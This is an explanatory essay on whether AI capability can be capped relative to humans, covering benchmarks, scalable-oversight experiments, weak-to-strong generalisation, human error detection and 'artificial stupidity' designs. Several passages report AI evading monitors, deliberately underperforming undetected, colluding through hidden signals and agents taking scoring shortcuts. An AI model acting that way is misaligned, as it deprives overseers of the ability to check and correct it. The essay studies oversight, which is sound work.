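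These figures are less exact than they look. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was that wide, Lee notes, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few tasks it could not solve. Adding longer tasks makes the estimates more precise, but only until models can solve those too.

A more basic problem for a relative limit is that METR's time horizon does not measure how far a model exceeds people. METR defines a task's length by how long people need to complete it, so a one-week horizon does not mean that a model is better than people at week-long tasks. If a system could do everything that people can, METR would have no failures from which to calculate a horizon, and it could not distinguish that system from a far more capable one.

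In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the horizons also exaggerate what models can do at work. He uses data that Google and OpenAI released about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. METR's 80% horizon for a leading model early in the year was four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times people with general skills, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster.

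Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to use time horizons to predict how soon AI will replace researchers. It matters less for judging how dangerous a system is, because a system that can try repeatedly does not need to be reliable. If each attempt to break into a network has a 50% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 99.9%. The benchmark may therefore overstate how useful a system is to an employer and still be a fair guide to the harm it could do to an opponent.

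METR has also tried comparing people and machines by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more below that budget, and people achieve more above it. METR applied the measure to a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though it calls this figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best of them gained about 1.5%.

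Comparing costs could still work after AI had overtaken people, because it makes sense to say that a system achieves the same result for a tenth of the money. It would also capture some of the advantages of speed and numbers that other tests miss. But it mixes ability with prices, so the same model would appear more capable if the price of computation halved.

ARC-AGI, a series of tests started by the AI researcher François Chollet, uses puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the third version, each puzzle is a small game-like environment that the player has to explore to discover its rules. People can solve all of these puzzles, so a system that fails some of them is still behind people on this kind of puzzle. Once a system solves them all, the test cannot measure further progress.

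Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues tried to cover human abilities more broadly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and mathematics, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and neither earned any points for storing new long-term memories. The test shows clearly what a model lacks, but its scores stop at 100%, so a system far better than any mathematician gets no more credit for mathematics than one that just meets the standard.

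The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, which has risen steadily for years. Naam calls it a general "IQ" score and reports a rule of thumb that every five-point rise corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a 15-point rise would correspond to tasks eight times as long. But Epoch scores only models, so the index, like perplexity, can show that one model is ahead of another but not how far either is from a person.

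### Is there a single scale?

Perhaps all these measures fall short because there is no single thing for them to measure. The most ambitious attempt to define one is from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for an agent's "universal intelligence" is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

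The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and one that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20.

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. An approximation might still mislead. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that an agent combining the AI programs of 2020 would have outperformed any single person on average over all possible problems. But people were in no danger of losing control to those programs, which did things like translate text and play games, so a measure that ranked their combination above people would be a poor basis for a limit.

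Chollet objects to measuring skill at all, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If a person reaches a certain level at chess after 500 games and a program needs 50 million, the person is more intelligent by this definition, even though they play equally well. This is a good account of what many people mean by intelligence. But a hacking system is no less dangerous because it needed a vast amount of practice, and a limit on learning efficiency alone would permit it. Efficiency matters more once people start using a system, because a fast learner may acquire abilities it did not have when its developer tested it.

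Yampolskiy and Chollet agree that human intelligence is not fully general. People can hardly multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or picture four dimensions. Programs can predict a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina, which Yampolskiy lists among the abilities people cannot learn. Chollet points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks humans can perform, since nobody would bother to include others. Such tests cannot detect abilities that people lack altogether, which are what Bostrom meant by quality superintelligence.

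Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and concludes that true AGI would already be superintelligent. The conclusion follows from the definition, but it doesn't help to measure actual systems, because none of them comes close to meeting that definition.

### Uneven abilities

AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The economics blog Noahpinion describes AI's abilities as spiky in different ways from human ones, but maintains that machines smarter than people have already arrived. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November results, models that could finish a week of programming failed to design any new AI evaluations that METR's staff judged useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One probable reason for this unevenness is that reinforcement learning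 works best where a computer can check the answer automatically, as in mathematics and programming.

An uneven profile makes it unclear what a relative limit would forbid. Suppose a law says that no system may be more than 1.5 times as capable as the best human expert, and testers give the expert 100 points for each ability, so that the limit is 150. A new system gets these invented scores:

| Ability | Score (best human expert = 100) |
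|---|---|
| Programming | 240 |
| Mathematics | 200 |
| Recalling facts | 180 |
| Persuasion | 120 |
| Choosing research questions | 70 |
| Learning on the job | 30 |

The system's average score is 140, which is just under the legal limit. Its highest score, 240, is far over the limit. Its lowest, 30, is below human level, and if the law used that score, the developer could make the system five times better at learning on the job before the law applied. If scores are capped at 100, as they are in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the average is 83, and the system still falls short of an expert.

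If the developer then improves only learning on the job, from 30 to 150, the average rises to 160 and the system becomes illegal, even though 150 is within the limit. The developer could bring the average back down by making the system worse at recalling facts, but that would do little to make it safer.

An AI's highest score on any single ability seems the best guide to its danger. Yampolskiy argues that an AI need not be general to be dangerous, because superiority in a few strategic domains is enough. Its weaknesses might limit it for a while, but a human accomplice or another program could make up for them. However, a limit on every ability would ban pocket calculators, which are far more than 1.5 times as good as any person at arithmetic. Legislators would have to choose which abilities matter and set a separate limit for each, so the law would no longer limit intelligence in general.

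They would also need scores for which "1.5 times" is meaningful, as it is for speed or cost. But nobody has a unit of persuasiveness. If a system persuades 60% of listeners and an expert persuades 40%, the system is not 1.5 times as persuasive in any sense that would carry over to a harder audience.

### Which humans are the standard?

The measured difference depends as much on which people the system is compared with as on which test is used. In the example, the system scored 200 for mathematics against the best expert's 100. Suppose a typical adult would score 10 on the same scale, and all the world's mathematicians working together would score 400. The system is then 20 times as good as the typical adult, twice as good as the expert and half as good as the whole profession. Under a limit of 1.5 times human ability, it is legal only if "human ability" means that of the whole profession.

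Existing measures compare AI with different groups of people. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and METR uses people with relevant skills. The choice of group can change the result a lot. If specialists are ten times faster than METR's testers, a task that takes the testers a 40-hour week takes a specialist four hours, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon shrinks by the same factor.

A limit based on the median adult would be too strict to be practical, because AI systems passed that standard in many subjects some time ago. Humanity as a whole is the most generous standard, and Yampolskiy thought that even his combined AI of 2020 might not have met it. But nobody can test eight billion people jointly, and they can't pool their knowledge quickly enough to respond to a system that acts within minutes.

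The case for a limit rests on people's ability to check and correct AI systems, so the most relevant comparison is with the people who would do the checking. They would be the best team that a developer or government could assemble, working in the time available. If 50 specialists would need a year to examine what a system produces in a day, they would not be much of a safeguard, however skilled they were. To compare a system with such a team, researchers would have to test how well the team could supervise it, rather than give both the same exam.

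## How large a gap can people still oversee?

Experiments on scalable oversight can show how well supervision works as the capability gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made a first attempt to quantify a safe gap. They matched language models of different strengths in games where one had to catch or contain the other, and estimated how the overseer's chance of success fell as its opponent became more capable. No people took part, so the results apply to human overseers only by analogy.

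### Oversight as a contest

Engels and colleagues borrowed the Elo score from chess, a rating in which the difference between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. If the overseer is D points behind the system it oversees, its chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

When their scores are equal, each side wins 50% of the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

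The formula also shows how hard it would be to meet a high safety standard. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the US requirement that a nuclear reactor have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. An overseer that failed only once in 10,000 contests would need a lead of about 1,600 points. It would have to be far better at overseeing than a generally more capable system was at evading it.

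This is possible because skill at a task does not simply follow general ability. Engels and colleagues gave each model a general score, taken from a website where users vote on which of two models answered better, and separate scores for overseeing and evading in each game. They propose that as general ability g rises, skill at a task E is flat, then climbs in a straight line, then goes flat again:

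- E = E₁ when g is below g₁, because the model cannot yet do the task.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂.
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂, because the model has mastered the task.

One test of this used a game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who stops on 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win. The models' scores followed the predicted shape fairly well, and levelled off once the models found this strategy.

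The slope α determines how much a gap in general ability matters. If skill at the task rises by half a point per point of general ability, a 400-point general gap is only a 200-point gap at the task, and the overseer's chance of success is 24%. If skill rises by two points per point, the same general gap becomes 800 points at the task, and the chance falls to 1%. Once both sides have mastered a task, the size of the general gap no longer matters, so even a superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses.

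### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight tries to cross a wide gap in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model more capable still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and D the gap between them at the task. If α is 1 for both overseeing and evading, the chance that n equal steps all succeed is

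P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

For a general gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | No head start (D = 400) | Overseer starts level at the task (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |

If neither side has a head start, models of equal general ability are equally good at overseeing and evading. Splitting a 400-point gap into two equal steps leaves each overseer 200 points behind, with a 24% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is only 5.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when there is no head start.

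If the overseer starts out as good at the task as a system that is more capable in general, the task favours overseers. In a two-step chain, the first overseer is 200 points less capable in general than the system it oversees but 200 points better at the game, so it wins 76% of the time. The second contest has the same odds, so the whole chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. A third step makes each contest easier but adds another chance to fail, and the chain's success rate falls to 55.7%.

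The calculation makes a big assumption, that a model that has lost one contest will reliably oversee the next. Catching a model's misbehaviour does not change its aims. The steps also may not be independent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, cites experiments in which agents colluded through signals hidden from their overseer, and others in which a model used as an evaluator favoured its own outputs. The paper suggests using a different model as the check, which would reduce the problem. If every model in a chain came from the same developer and shared a flaw, adding steps would do little to reveal it.

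### Debate and three other games

Engels and colleagues then used four games that were more realistic. In Debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who cannot see the source text picks the winner. The hope is that a judge can recognise a sound objection, even one the judge could not have thought of. Earlier studies had found that judges can be more accurate when they hear from stronger models.

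The results of single debates were fairly encouraging, though each of the four question sets had only 20 questions. On three sets, judges did better as their general ability rose, but debaters did not. On the fourth, neither side's score changed much.

Engels and colleagues used these results and the theory of nested oversight to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point general gap, using the best number of steps for each game. They estimated 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The estimates were lower for larger gaps.

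At this gap, the judge in Debate would have been right barely more often than by guessing. Debate appears to do far better than the other games because a guess would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others.

None of these estimates is precise enough to write into a rule. The strongest of the 14 models was only 274 points above the weakest, so a 400-point gap lies outside the range the experiments covered. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines to reach it and assumed that no model's skill levelled off. They acknowledge that:

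- they calculated the results of nested oversight from single contests and did not run whole chains;
- they instructed models to be deceptive, whereas training them to be so would have been more realistic;
- the website's scores are an imperfect measure of general ability;
- debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

The models also date from early 2025 or before. The more lasting findings are that results differ widely between games and that the balance between overseer and evader shifts with ability at a different rate in each.

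Even oversight with a high success rate may not be enough if developers rely on it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life", the time after which there is an even chance that people have lost control. If each new generation of AI brings a probability p of permanently losing control, and generations are τ apart, the half-life is τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p). With a new generation every six months, the half-life is about 3.3 years if the risk is 10% per generation, and about 34 years if it is 1%. Doubling the time between generations doubles the half-life, which is an argument for mandatory waits like the one Amodei proposes.

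### Strong students of weak teachers

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a strong model learns from a weak one and outperforms it. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a system more capable than they are.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the set-up. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, mistakes included. They train a large model on these labels and, for comparison, train the same large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

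gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Burns and colleagues found that students surpassed their teachers, but that simple training on the weak labels did not bring out the students' full ability.

In later experiments, the share of the gap recovered varied widely with the models and the training method. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on text unlike their training text. Simple training recovered 11% of the gap for one pair of models and 30% for another. A new method that used three weak teachers raised this to 75% and 86%, but another method left both students worse than their teachers. The gaps were only about four percentage points of accuracy, so recovering 11% meant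 an improvement of less than half a point.

The size of the gap mattered too. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a large student gained more from a teacher of its own size than from a much smaller one. But using a larger student could also increase the gain, so a wider gap was not always worse. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found a clearer pattern on six benchmarks. Models trained on easy problems did worse as the test problems got harder. This weakens the hope that people could label the problems they understand and AI could generalize from those labels to the problems they don't.

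The most impressive result so far came from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, 2026) that they spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly.

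The 97% figure also depended on letting the agents submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and receive a score calculated from the correct answers. People overseeing a superhuman system would not have the correct answers to the questions they wanted it to solve. The agents also found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, which raised the score without using the weak teacher. The experiment shows that AI can speed up research on oversight when somebody can grade the results, and that people still need to check how it got them.

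None of these methods seems to have become routine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also found no literature on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

### How well people catch mistakes

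Evidence suggests that human oversight can fail long before an AI system becomes superhuman. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a "silent" defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

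Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have been zero.

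Lack of effort was only part of the problem. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in just 35, and in five of those they did not realise what the evidence meant. Skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Feedback also helped, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51% after participants had seen the results of their first three tasks.

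Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects in short exercises, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to justify more checking. Only seven participants were advanced programmers. The study therefore does not show how often a professional team would miss a serious error. But the defects were well within human understanding, so the figures are some evidence of ordinary inattention, which a larger capability gap would be unlikely to reduce.

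The rate also varied by task, from 8% to 75%. If five people reviewed the same code independently at these rates, at least one would catch the easier defect 99.9% of the time, but the harder one only 34%. Adding reviewers works much better when each reviewer already has a good chance of seeing the problem.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that whether overseers detect errors depends on how easy the errors are to detect as well as on the overseers' ability. They add that overseers need effective ways to intervene. Without them, an organisation may create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

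### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes actual oversight from the capacity for it, because a company may have the staff and tools to review its systems' work but choose not to in order to save money.

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes to its code each day, and each change needs half an hour of review, for a total of 500 hours a day. Staff have time for 240 hours but do only 150, so the oversight gap is 350 hours. If a new model is no more intelligent but works twice as fast, the review needed rises to 1,000 hours a day and the oversight gap to 850. The capability gap has grown only in speed, but the share of changes that go unreviewed has risen from 70% to 85%.

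Automation could also narrow the oversight gap. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs, that continuous monitoring is more acceptable for them than for human employees, and that more capable systems might make fewer errors. But researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and each decision may matter more as progress speeds up. Nobody yet knows which effects will be larger, so Chan and colleagues want companies to track things like how researchers spend their time and how often errors escape review. Companies could do this without deciding how intelligent their systems are.

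### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Human reviewers increasingly depend on chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI wants its first threshold to focus on monitorability, and its experience with GPT-6 Astra helps explain why. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model in September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tests measure how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its own misbehaviour, according to the system card passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The Stack reported that Astra revealed less than Sol at most output lengths. Astra was also much better at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's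 internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text. It stresses that the evasion results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra behaved better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Taken at face value, these results mean OpenAI narrowed the value gap but made it harder to check that it had done so. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

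The cause may lie partly in the model's design. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm, and said they had limited the technique's use. Gizmodo noted that in 2025 Pachocki had co-written a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". If design is part of the cause, one model could be much harder for people to oversee than another of equal intelligence, yet a limit on intelligence would apply equally to both.

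### Different gaps for different tasks

The evidence does not support any single safe distance between AI and its overseers. A person can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, however intelligent the system that solved it. With a 20-year economic plan, the best evidence of a mistake may arrive long after anyone can correct it, so people might struggle to oversee a system even slightly better than they are at such planning.

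Tools can make some tasks easier to check. If a developer requires a system to submit its code with a proof, and a simple program can verify that proof, people no longer have to follow every line. They still have to make sure the proof covers what they wanted. For example, someone who forgot to specify how billing code should handle refunds could get a valid proof that the code adds up charges correctly, even if it handles refunds incorrectly.

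A general-purpose model can do both the sudoku and the economic plan. Regulators who wanted to preserve oversight would have to restrict what people use such a model for, or set its limit by the hardest-to-check work it might do. To set that limit, they could plant errors in a system's work and count how many its overseers catch, much as Dissanayake and colleagues did. Developers could deploy more capable systems for a given kind of work only while overseers kept catching nearly all the planted errors. But people can only plant errors they understand, and a much more capable system might make errors they don't.

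## Could a machine be designed to stay within human mental limits?

If people can oversee AI only while the capability gap stays fairly small, developers could try to build machines that cannot greatly exceed human abilities. One way is to restrict the memory, speed or knowledge of a general-purpose system. Another is to assemble a system from parts that reason as people do, so that its abilities and mistakes stay roughly human. Both ideas are more specific than OpenAI's proposal about what engineers would have to do.

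### Stunting

Designers might stunt a system, in Bostrom's sense, by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or keeping certain information from it. Bostrom thought a lightly stunted system might still be clever enough to get round its restrictions, while a heavily stunted one would be no more useful than ordinary software. He also doubted that anyone could keep a very intelligent system ignorant, since it might infer a lot about its makers from its own code and circuits.

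In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls systems with similar restrictions "limited AI". A narrow system might help with safety research but be bad at manipulating people because it doesn't understand human psychology. A short-sighted system would pursue goals only over the next few hours, so it would have no reason to behave well today in order to gain power next year. Karnofsky guesses that developers will eventually be able to build very powerful systems whose limits make them relatively safe, but that systems without such limits will be even more powerful.

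The limits would rule out some valuable work. A system with no goals beyond the next few hours would manage a pension fund badly, and one without knowledge of psychology could not treat depression. Karnofsky hopes that limited systems could at least do research on making systems without these limits safe. He adds that they might also speed up research on making AI more capable, so the outcome would depend heavily on which research their owners chose.

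### Artificial stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, tried to put numbers on such restrictions. They call a machine artificially stupid at a task if its designers deliberately limit it to match human performance. Game designers already do this when they make an enemy miss its first shot, so that the player has time to notice the attack. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to hold a general AI system at or below the ability of an average person, and they based their limits on estimates of what the brain can do:

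| Resource | Estimate for people | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | 10^10 to 10^15 bits | About 10 Mb may be enough; over 10 Gb is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three items |
| Processing time | Up to 0.1 seconds for a complex image | Artificial delays, longer for harder choices |
| Operations per second | At most 10^17 | No more than a person's |

The lower storage figure comes from Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed the test in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He thought a machine might need up to a billion bits to pass, and that the technology of 1950 could supply ten million. Trazzi and Yampolskiy misread him as saying that ten million might be enough. The upper figure comes from Wikipedia, whose English text took up about 12 Gb when compressed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that a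 system with 10 Gb could carry an offline copy and would be "qualitatively superintelligent" because it had direct access to all human knowledge. But a teenager with a phone has the same access and still cannot do intellectual work that is beyond everyone else.

The unit is also unclear. Trazzi and Yampolskiy count Turing's figure in bits, but their source for storage prices gives the cost per gigabyte, or eight gigabits. If they mean gigabytes, the limit allows a language model about 5 billion weights at the usual 16 bits each, or 20 billion if its developer rounds each weight to 4 bits and accepts some loss of accuracy. If they mean gigabits, it allows only 625 million weights at 16 bits or 2.5 billion at 4 bits.

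Google's Gemma 3 4B, which anyone can download, takes up less than 9 gigabytes. Models of this size can hold a conversation, summarise a report and write short programs, though they make many more mistakes than the leading models. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta, needs about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. A 10-gigabyte limit, though based on the size of an encyclopedia, would therefore allow some useful systems today and exclude the most capable ones.

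Regulators would have to keep lowering a limit on a system's storage as developers learn to fit more ability into the same space. GPT-3, released in 2020, needs about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and models a fortieth of that size now beat it on many standard tests. Regulators would also have to cut the system off from the internet, or it could look up whatever it had no room to store.

### Speed and working memory

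The cap on operations would be very loose for a language model. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. At 10^17 operations per second, it could produce more than 120,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, every second across all its conversations. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a shorter follow-up, also cites an estimate for the brain that is a thousand times lower. Even the lower figure would allow about 120 tokens a second, some 30 times the speed of human speech.

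Trazzi and Yampolskiy expected their memory limits to keep a system well below the cap. Its working memory would hold two or three pointers, each giving the location of one chunk of information in long-term storage. To compare ten routes for a railway, the system would have to load two or three, record which was best, and load the next. This is slow, but a system that can keep notes can eventually compare any number of routes, much as people do with pencil and paper. Language models, by contrast, take in a whole prompt at once, sometimes hundreds of thousands of tokens, so engineers would have to replace the design rather than adjust it to impose these limits.

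The artificial delays would follow Hick's law, under which the time people take to choose rises in proportion to the uncertainty of the choice, measured in bits. Two equally likely options carry one bit, eight carry three, and about a million carry 20. If each bit added 0.15 seconds, a system would take 0.45 seconds to choose among eight options and only three seconds to choose among a million. No person could choose among a million options that quickly, and Hick's law describes only choices among a few familiar options. The delay would therefore leave a machine superhuman at large searches, which computers are already good at.

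Delay is the easiest of these limits to apply to present models. A company could already slow its model to the speed of human speech, giving people time to read what it wrote. But customers pay for speed, and whoever controlled the system could remove the delay just as easily.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that restricting hardware is not enough. The brain evolved for particular tasks and may be inefficient at others, so a better-designed mind could do more with fewer operations and think better than a person even at human speed. They therefore assume that further limits in the software will keep the quality of a machine's thinking near human level and stop it from buying more computing power online.

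### Biases as safeguards

To limit the quality of its thinking, Trazzi and Yampolskiy would give the system human biases. They list 14 that might make it safer, including:

- the planning fallacy, or underestimating how long a project will take, which would spoil any plan to take over;
- functional fixedness, or using things only for their normal purpose, which would discourage hacking;
- status quo bias, which would make it prefer to leave things as they are;
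- the spotlight effect, or overestimating how many people are watching, which would make it behave well even with little supervision.

Many of these biases could do harm as easily as good. The planning fallacy has probably encouraged some people to start wars because they expected a quick victory. Confirmation bias would strengthen a system's belief that it should help people, but only if it already held that belief. Functional fixedness would make a system worse at inventing. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that biases can lead to irrational behaviour and advise caution, but they do not explain how to build one into a machine.

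The spotlight effect seems the most promising bias, because developers have trouble with models that recognise when someone is testing them. A system that always thought someone was watching would have less reason to behave differently in tests. But Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest preventing the system from knowing that anyone is observing it, which would work against this bias.

Their plan to prevent self-improvement has a similar weakness. They would forbid the system to rewrite its code, or encrypt the code to make changes harder. They don't expect the system to talk people into lifting the restriction, because with human-level intelligence it would lack superhuman powers of persuasion. But it could succeed without such powers, just as ordinary fraudsters persuade people to reveal their passwords every day.

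### Is specifying human limits as hard as passing for human?

Trazzi and Yampolskiy doubt that anyone could easily write down the limits of human thought in full. Their argument uses the idea of reduction from computer science. One problem reduces to another if an efficient way to solve the second would also provide an efficient way to solve the first. It runs as follows:

1. An "AI-problem" is any problem that all of humanity together could solve.
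2. Every AI-problem reduces to a general Turing test, because the judge can put it to the machine as a question. The test is therefore at least as hard as any AI-problem.
3. A complete specification of human mental limits would show which questions a person can answer in a given time and which answers people are likely to give.
4. A machine with that specification could pass the general Turing test.
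5. Producing the specification is therefore at least as hard as passing the test, and so as hard as any AI-problem.

The claim about reduction looks wrong, because an ordinary person passes the Turing test without being able to solve every problem that humanity can solve together. Most people asked to prove a difficult theorem would say they had no idea how, and a machine could say the same. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy would not give it away.

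The argument also works only if the specification includes the answers people would give, which makes the specification a full model of human thought. A list of limits could be much shorter. It might include the fact that nobody can read a thousand pages in a minute, but not instructions for writing a convincing love letter.

Even if a full specification were that hard, a designer who wants only an upper bound may not need one. An engineer can ensure that a robot is no stronger than most adults by fitting a motor that lifts no more than ten kilograms, without a complete theory of human muscles. This works because the motor's rating reliably determines how much the robot can lift. Memory and speed determine a mind's abilities less reliably, which is a more serious problem for artificial stupidity than the difficulty of describing people completely.

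### Playing a human in the Turing test

Language models have since passed short, controlled Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran two randomised tests on separate groups of people. Each judge held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without the persona. They chose Llama 3.1 405B with a persona 56% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

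Artificial stupidity contributed to this success. The persona limited what the model appeared to know, and Jones and Bergen delayed its replies. Rao (2026) reports in *AI has passed the Turing test* that the personas worked partly by causing the models to make human-like mistakes.

None of this is a general Turing test, in which a judge can ask anything for as long as necessary. Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human* reports that GPT-5 scored 59.3% in a later 15-minute version, which suggests that longer conversations may be harder to fake. Local knowledge could matter too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a model that passed in Finland but leaves open whether it would pass in other social settings.

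A score of 73% does not show perfect imitation either, since judges would pick an exact imitation as the human about half the time. GPT-4.5 probably scored higher by matching how judges expected a person to behave, which is a different skill from knowing the limits of human thought.

GPT-4.5 lost no ability when it played someone less knowledgeable. With different instructions, the same model could answer questions it had just pretended not to understand. The persona therefore doesn't work as a safety limit, which has to remove an ability rather than hide it. Testers may struggle to tell whether an ability is missing or hidden, especially with models like Astra, which can deliberately underperform without being detected.

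### What its authors and a rival view say against it

Trazzi and Yampolskiy name four limitations of their design:

- It assumes that developers can build general AI by emulating the brain with neural networks, and that this approach will succeed first.
- Preventing a system from improving its own hardware or software may be very difficult, and may conflict with corrigibility, which means letting people correct the system.
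- A system under such heavy constraints may not be able to show general intelligence at all.
- Nobody could extend the design into a safe superintelligence.

The assumption about brain emulation has held up worst. Language models are neural networks, but their developers did not build them by copying the parts of a brain, so limits taken from the brain fit them badly. The last limitation does not matter to anyone who wants AI to stay near the human level permanently. In their 2020 paper, Trazzi and Yampolskiy add the practical difficulty that no one has gathered standardised data on human limits in one place.

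Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, compare artificial stupidity with a rival view they call "eternal creativity", which draws on the physicist David Deutsch. On this view, regulators should ask whether a system can consciously create and understand explanations, which matters much more than its level of intelligence. Supporters argue that speed and memory do not make minds profoundly different, because technology can even out these differences. They would rather enhance the abilities of people and machines than restrict machines.

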